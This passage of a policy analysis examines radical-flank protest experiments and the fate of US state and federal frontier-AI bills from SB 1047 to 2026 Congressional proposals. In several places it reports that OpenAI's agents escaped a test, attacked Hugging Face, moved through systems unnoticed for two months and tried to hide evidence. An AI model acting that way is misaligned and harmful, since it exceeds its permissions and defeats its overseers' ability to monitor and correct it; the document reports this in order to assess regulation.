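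Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the larger one, participants read about a climate group called Climate Action Today, whose aim and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and said how much they supported it.

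Average support for the moderate group was 73 when the other group was violent and 69 when it was peaceful. The difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. An earlier experiment on animal rights had a similar result. The violent groups themselves lost support, but participants' views on wider climate and animal issues did not change.

The two descriptions came one straight after the other, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have sharpened the contrast. In real life, people might hear about the moderates weeks later and remember only that the movement throws stones. Other experiments give mixed results:

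- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a test on 8,001 French people. Extreme protests reduced support for the protesters and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did nothing for a more moderate group.
- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, showed people invented news stories. In a British experiment about university catering, radicals raised support for moderates. In an American one about fracking, the measurable change was lower support for the radicals.
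- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruption hurt the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence that it hurt the cause.

Real protests offer a further check. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) report this link for protests by the British group Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Attention may be the larger benefit of a radical flank, and experiments that ask people to read a description can't measure it. But the French study, the largest of the experiments, found a loss of support for the policies themselves,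 so a movement that counts on its radicals to help is taking a real risk.

### Aims, tactics and motives in the AI debate

People worried about AI differ mainly in their aims, but in the experiments tactics mattered rather than aims. Among participants in the climate study who read about peaceful groups, support for the moderates averaged 70.2 when the other group wanted to end fossil fuels within a year and 68.4 when it wanted a 15-year phase-out. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is the closest match to the AI debate because both groups are peaceful and fear the same thing, but one demands a far stricter remedy. It suggests that Krueger's call for a moratorium neither makes licensing look moderate nor reduces support for it, at least with the general public.

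Tactics could still become an issue. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a purported threat from an activist linked to Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Simpson and colleagues expect a moderate group to gain more when it publicly distances itself from radicals, and less when opponents persuade people that the two are the same.

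Attacks on motives differ from arguments over aims. An organiser at PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety treat certain companies as the good guys when all the companies are in the same race to the bottom. He may be right, but someone who hears this from a person who fears AI, and then hears Burry call the companies self-serving, has been told twice not to trust them. In the experiments, the moderate and radical groups never accused each other of bad faith, so we can learn little from the results about how such accusations affect public support.

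## State laws that failed and state laws that passed

State bills show how legislators behave when they have to vote on a law, which experiments on the public can't do. Several American states have considered frontier AI bills since 2024, and many share clauses, so it is fairly easy to see what changed between a bill that failed and one that passed. California is the most useful example, because state senator Scott Wiener sent the same governor a strict bill and, a year later, a mild one.

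### What SB 1047 required

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer had five main duties:

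1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for danger.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, it had to check whether the model could cause critical harm.
3. It could not release or use the model in this way if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
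4. Every year it had to send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor.
5. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to identify customers who could be training such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve updates to the thresholds.

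SB 1047 did not require developers to get a license or other permission before training or releasing a model, although the attorney general could ask a court to stop them. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) mentioned the lack of licensing when it called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. But the bill also made it illegal to release an unreasonably dangerous model.

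### Opponents who accepted the danger

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Supporters included Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed it.

OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the extinction statement and had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company argued that a state law would drive away talent and that only a federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the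 bill's provisions in the letter.

By that account, OpenAI objected to the state, rather than the federal government, making the rules. But Congress had passed no comparable law, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was the status quo. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and two other California Democrats in Congress also urged a veto, saying that the bill could stifle innovation and that Congress was already working on AI.

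Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill too. Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's letters show unusually clearly what one company would and would not accept in a law. In July 2024, Anthropic told the Assembly that it would not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). It accepted that catastrophic risks were serious and that companies had too little incentive to manage them. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred.

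Anthropic based this partly on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and they still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered. They thought a new agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse. The company wanted developers to write their own protocols and share liability if an inadequate protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This would leave companies free to experiment, but liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

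Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests in August. The second bill, SB 53, later granted several that they had refused:

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new agency for frontier models | A smaller board, with some powers moved to an existing agency | No board |
| No lawsuits over the content of a protocol before harm occurs | Narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow the company's own framework |
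| Courts weigh the quality of the protocol when deciding liability | Yes | No such clause |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks required | No checks |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors covered | Contractors left out |

After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic would not support the bill before the amendments, but now slightly preferred it to no bill. In the letter, it blamed much of the opposition on burdens that had little to do with catastrophe and that the bill's supporters had taken too long to remove.

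### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He gave three main reasons for rejecting this remedy:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security.
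- It ignored how people used a model, and applied the same strict standards to basic functions as to critical decisions.
- It was not based on an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were actually developing.

He also worried about innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The veto is a better example than most of disagreement over remedies blocking action. The governor, who alone could still stop the bill, accepted the danger and wanted safety protocols, but he left the status quo in place because he disliked the bill's remedy. That reading assumes he gave his real reasons, and the law he signed a year later casts doubt on the first two.

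### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier AI. Its leaders were Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, their final report recommended that developers disclose risks and safeguards, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It argued for making AI companies reveal their own findings, citing the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. It also stressed independent evaluation.

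Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May 2025. In September the Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 and the Senate approved it 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

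The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) compares the two bills in detail. Besides the changes in the table above, the main differences are:

- **Dropped:** the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the annual independent audits.
- **Kept:** a written safety plan (now called a frontier AI framework), incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for a public computing cluster.
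- **Added:** a public report on each new model, regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, a way for the public to report incidents, and a yearly review of which developers the law should cover.

Wiener had already made substantial concessions on SB 53 before the final votes. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. To meet opponents' objections, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

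Newsom and Anthropic both changed position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Li opposed SB 1047 and later led the group whose report shaped SB 53, though she did not necessarily endorse every clause. At the last committee hearing, however, two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

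Three of these groups pointed out that SB 53 had the same fault Newsom had found in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so it misses even more of the small but dangerous models he had worried about. His own experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size, citing DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. SB 53 also ignores where people use a model.

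Newsom may have thought these gaps mattered less in a law that only requires disclosure, or that the yearly review would close them. But the biggest difference between the bill he vetoed and the one he signed is how much each demands of the companies. The outcome resembles the example of strict, middle and mild groups, where the mild group holds a veto and only a reporting law can pass.

### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

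New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required a safety framework, as SB 53 does, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final law cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News (2026) reported that developers had to register from November 2026.

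Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, a rule that California had removed from SB 53. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it describes, which the state can't learn from the company's own report.

California returned to outside checks on AI in 2026 with two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as first introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

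*The Merits of SB 813*, whose signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, praised the 2025 draft for its ability to adapt as the technology changed. The same four professors had called SB 1047, which proposed a quite different remedy, the bare minimum. Their support for both bills counts against the idea that people worried about AI will accept only their own first choice.

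In 2025 a supporter of strict rules might have opposed SB 53 because it no longer required audits, fearing that a weak law would take the place of a strong one. Within about a year, another state had passed a law requiring audits, and Anthropic was asking the federal government for independent evaluators. Nobody can say whether audits would have come sooner if SB 53 had failed, but its passage did not end the demand for them.

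### A similar bill fails in Utah

Utah's HB 286 was about as mild as SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and gave them 15 days to report an incident. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a state that Republicans control.

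A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. Both accounts could be true, since a sponsor may withdraw a bill he expects to lose.

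The White House could not formally veto the Utah bill, but it told the majority leader, who has great influence over what the Senate passes, that the bill was unfixable. That looks more like opposition to any such state law than a preference for a different remedy.

The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though local races depend on much besides AI. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, and legislators are considering adding mandatory audits.

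Even people who like the idea of audits see difficulties with them. Fiefia worries about conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants legislators to first decide what an audit would measure.

### What separates the cases

Narrowing the bill clearly helped in California. The governor vetoed a bill in 2024, then signed a much weaker one from the same sponsor, SB 53, in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found the same pattern across the states. But HB 286 was nearly as narrow as SB 53 and still failed, so narrowing a bill is not enough when someone powerful wants no state law at all. Illinois enacted a duty that California had considered too demanding.

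It is hard to tell whether company support or narrower scope helped a bill pass, because Anthropic became more supportive as the California bills became milder. Its lukewarm support for SB 1047 came only five weeks before the veto and didn't prevent it. SB 53 passed with Anthropic's firm backing, over the objections of several business groups. California legislators didn't need the whole industry to agree, but it probably helped that a leading developer said the rules were workable.

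New evidence of danger may have played some part. When the experts' report came out, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the companies' own tests revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". But the most alarming event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came about ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't explain that law. The Utah Senate had dropped HB 286 before the attack too, and the bill's return in 2027 will test whether the attack changed any minds there.

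The two bills seem to have failed for different reasons. SB 1047 failed because the governor, who agreed that AI was dangerous, rejected the bill's remedy. That led to a year's delay and a weaker law. HB 286 failed after pressure from the White House, which had not offered Utah another remedy. It might have failed even if everyone in the state who worried about AI had agreed on what to do.

### Whether the new laws reduce the danger

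In 2024 Anthropic made a good case against relying on transparency alone, warning that companies could publish very weak safety plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 adds fines, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law can fine. No agency can use the law to block the release of a model for being too dangerous.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but allows the developer to rewrite it. A large developer that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it does not forbid that kind of change.

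The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

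The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify. No injuries have been reported. The agents tried to hide evidence, so the clause on deception might apply, but they had started out in a test, and lawyers could argue about what the test was meant to provoke. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because its definition included a model acting without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely. Neither bill would have revealed the two months in which the agents moved through other systems unnoticed, because a company couldn't have reported activity it hadn't discovered.

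Supporters of SB 53 make the more modest claim that it helps keep developers from abandoning safety practices they already follow. Several developers already published safety policies and test results, but they could have stopped at any time. Anthropic told legislators that competition would give companies growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a law binding all of them would reduce that pressure. The law also prohibits companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their safety frameworks. It helps most with companies that would otherwise have neglected safety, and does little about a careful company that is mistaken about its model.

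The whistleblower protection could help employees reveal dangers that a company would rather hide, but it covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he would probably not have qualified.

Disclosure reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names. The summary could persuade legislators to pass a stricter law, but customers and investors won't be able to use it to avoid a careless developer.

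## Congress in 2026

While states were passing their own laws on frontier AI, the White House asked Congress for a single federal law that would override them. Its framework of 20 March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In *White House doubles down on AI bill*, Mueller (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called a bipartisan law a "big challenge" but said the administration was "very optimistic". Keith reported on 2 December that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

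### What preemption would change

*Preemption* means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It can act as a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or as a floor, which only stops them from doing less. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and one state gave them 72 hours. The state's shorter deadline would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling.

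A federal floor is harder to apply to whole laws. One state might require audits but allow slow incident reports, while another requires fast reports but no audits, and somebody would have to decide whether each law is stricter than the federal one.

Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. Schruers also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That is a reasonable point about AI products in general, but small businesses don't train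 frontier models.

Supporters of preemption had already lost twice in Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, House Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to a coalition, ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, that objected to removing state laws without a meaningful federal standard.

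Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. A statute would be much harder to challenge than an executive order, so supporters of a single standard had good reason to return to Congress.

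If Congress does nothing, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois remain in force. A legislator who values those laws can reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one that preempts them, even if they would support the same federal law without preemption.

### Five proposals

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Remedy | Federal body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, independent audits and emergency orders | Commerce Department |
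| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working way to shut a system down, which the government can order a company to use | Department of Homeland Security |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D) | Security standards for organisations that use AI agents | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a safety agency exists | A new agency |
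| Senate draft | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), Thune (R) | A duty to prevent catastrophe, government tests and a power to block unsafe models | Commerce Department |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June and introduced it on 23 July. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because a model can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. But the secretary could act only after learning of the danger, and nobody noticed those agents for two months.

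The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws and protections for children. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the preemption would last three years and that it made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose own bill failed, told the December panel that three years was "a lifetime in AI". A safety group had also complained in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

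The Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This depends on someone noticing the incident in time, and it would do little about open weights that others had already downloaded. The Stop Rogue AI Act is narrower. It would have NIST, a standards body within the Commerce Department, describe several layers of protection for organisations that use AI agents.

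Sanders and Greg Casar's ban is the strictest of the five. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems without permission, and Amodei said AI was already speeding up AI research. If a system must meet every criterion, the ban might not apply for years, but if one or two are enough, it could cover models that companies already have. In either case, the pause would start at once and last until the new agency existed.

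Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act together, since none of them prevents the others from working. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill conflicts with the other proposals, because they all let development continue. The other serious conflict is over federal preemption of state laws, which would leave supporters of strict state laws with less than they have now.

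### From momentum to standstill in the Senate

The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors. They included John Thune, the Republican majority leader as of September, and Ted Cruz, then chair of the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that tests AI models. Thune and Amy Klobuchar had gotten a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that people close to the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill. Given Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill, the resignation more likely sped up their work than started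 it.

Reuters described the draft on 11 September and added details four days later in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The plan at that point had six parts, all still under negotiation:

1. Developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm.
2. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps.
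3. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products.
4. If the government judged a model unsafe, it could block its release.
5. The company could challenge that decision in federal court.
6. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

This proposal goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't let the state block a model for being dangerous. In some ways it resembles SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. But it was unclear what would count as "reasonable" under SB 1047, and a company with good lawyers could argue about that for a long time.

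*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that senators disagreed about how far to go. Two days earlier, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had posted her concerns on X. On 14 September Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said existing powers over the companies were enough, which suggested that he would not sign the bill.

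Thune told reporters the same day that Congress could deal with the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. The next day he sounded less sure that the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut".

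On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the two sides still had no agreement and that he was "frustrated by that". Any committee vote would have to wait for the *lame duck*, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

### What the senators disagreed about

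The three negotiators did not publish their draft, but their statements differ on which dangers it should cover. Cruz wrote on X that he wanted to address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the greatest risks from AI models and wanted developers to work with government experts to test them. A law limited to biological and nuclear weapons would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although that attack was one reason for the new interest in a law.

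Lawmakers also had not settled how much power the government should have to block a model. If officials have to convince a judge first, the company can keep selling the model while the case continues, but if their order takes effect at once, the company has to stop selling it before challenging the order. This difference could matter more than anything else in the bill for a model that might escape control.

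Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had commented on earlier versions. She mainly objected to a "light-touch" law and to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor on 15 September, she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards".

Cantwell's own plan followed on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets federal standards. This comes close to a licence, whereas the Senate draft would let developers release a model unless the government stopped them. Cantwell's plan also covers cyberattacks, loss of control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape from secure test environments.

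Even that plan did not settle whether federal law would preempt state laws. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, criticized it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* for not dealing with differing state laws. Cato liked the plan's reliance on NIST because companies usually follow NIST's guidance voluntarily. But Cantwell wants enforceable standards, so their agreement on NIST may end once penalties are drafted.

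Cantwell's objections mattered because Thune needed some Democratic votes, though she could not block the bill alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats. Some Democrats might not have voted for a bill that their party's senior member on the subject called too weak.

Disagreements with Anthropic may also have contributed to the delay. A brief Newsquawk item (2026), relaying unnamed sources of the news site Punchbowl, reports that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when these disagreements put their agreement on hold. The evidence is weak because the item doesn't say what the disagreements were. If the report is right, Anthropic, which had publicly asked for strict federal rules, helped delay them over their terms, much as it had withheld its support from SB 1047 until legislators amended that bill.

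### The White House Accord

On the day Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill, Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six company heads: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord left open the possibility of future regulation but relied mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

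The accord and the Senate draft both involve auditors, but the draft would let the commerce secretary send them in and let the government act on what they found. A company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's anger. Trump had said two weeks earlier that AI needed no guardrail except himself, but he evidently could accept outside scrutiny if it was voluntary.

That day Cruz also blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board, though he said he wanted a bill of his own. If he did this to protect his own draft, pursuing one remedy blocked another. But if he objects to any new safety body, he might have blocked the bill anyway.

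### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put their majorities on 1 December at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those who feared extinction.

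The newly elected members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and wants independently verified safety standards and fines. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Both are Democrats, and their party's leaders had not chosen between these approaches by early December.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to override only state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does. Her new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

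The change removes one of the main Democratic objections but also much of what the industry hoped to gain. A company would still have to follow every stricter state law as well as the new federal one. Some developers may accept a federal floor, since OpenAI favoured building on state measures in June, including Illinois's fairly strict law. Schruers wants consistent rules across all 50 states, which a floor wouldn't provide.

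Democrats were also arguing about which committee should write the rules. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, would not rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it in November to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers. On 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported the idea.

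The dispute over which department should take the lead on AI is about power within Congress, but it can affect which remedy wins. The FRONTIER Act gives the main role to the Commerce Department, the Kill Switch Act gives it to Homeland Security, and a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Each choice favours the committee that oversees the department. Trahan defends her choice of Commerce on other grounds, saying that it would work in public view and not inside the national security agencies.

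On 4 December, WPXI reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas might make it into a final law. Members had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a new Senate committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills.

### Whether the people with a veto accepted the danger

Disagreement about remedies can explain inaction only if the people who could block a bill believed the danger was real. In September, the president and House Speaker Mike Johnson did not believe this, at least about the danger in the form that Coxon described. Johnson called the warnings about human extinction overstated. He said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

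Trump's position is a little more complicated than his "hoax" remark suggests. In March he had asked Congress for a federal law, mainly to override the states, and in June he had signed an order that suggested companies let the government review new models for 30 days before release. The five aims WPXI lists for the March framework do not include preventing a catastrophe. They are protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI.

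Trump is like the veto player in the earlier example who accepts only looser rules than the status quo. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Even with the majorities elected in November and every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Senators Thune, Cruz, Cantwell and Klobuchar all accepted that some AI risks are catastrophic and wanted a law about them. The most influential senators therefore broadly accepted the danger but could not agree on a remedy. This supports the claim that disagreement over remedies blocks action, but only for the Senate stage of the process. Cruz's emphasis on biological and nuclear threats also suggests that the senators did not all have the same danger in mind.

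Disagreement among the senators stopped their bill, but even if they had agreed in September, Johnson would still have had to call a vote and Trump would have had to sign it. Trump may also have made the disagreement worse, because a senator has little reason to accept a compromise that allies call too weak when the president seems likely to veto the bill.

A Senate united behind a popular bill might have pressured Trump to change his mind. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans were willing to contradict him. The retiring senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted regulation to start with the industry.

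### The calendar, lobbying and a reason to wait

Even the Senate had only three weeks of work scheduled before the election. That explains why a bill still in draft did not become law by November, but Congress had already been discussing AI for years. The Senate also found time for a related subject after the election, voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that covers data centres' energy costs, among other things.

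Lobbying is harder to assess because the companies wanted different things. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported in March that AI lobbyists were turning from the White House to Congress. In June, Altman went from office to office promoting OpenAI's plan for mandatory tests and said that people seemed to have "a very shared view" of what mattered. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* found several competing proposals and lawmakers in both parties who were uneasy about working with the industry at all. Hawley, for instance, did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory.

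The industry's repeated defeats on preemption show that it couldn't get everything it wanted. It could still have blocked measures it disliked, since one reluctant committee chair can stop a bill. Apart from the thin report about Anthropic, there is no clear evidence that lobbying stopped the Senate draft.

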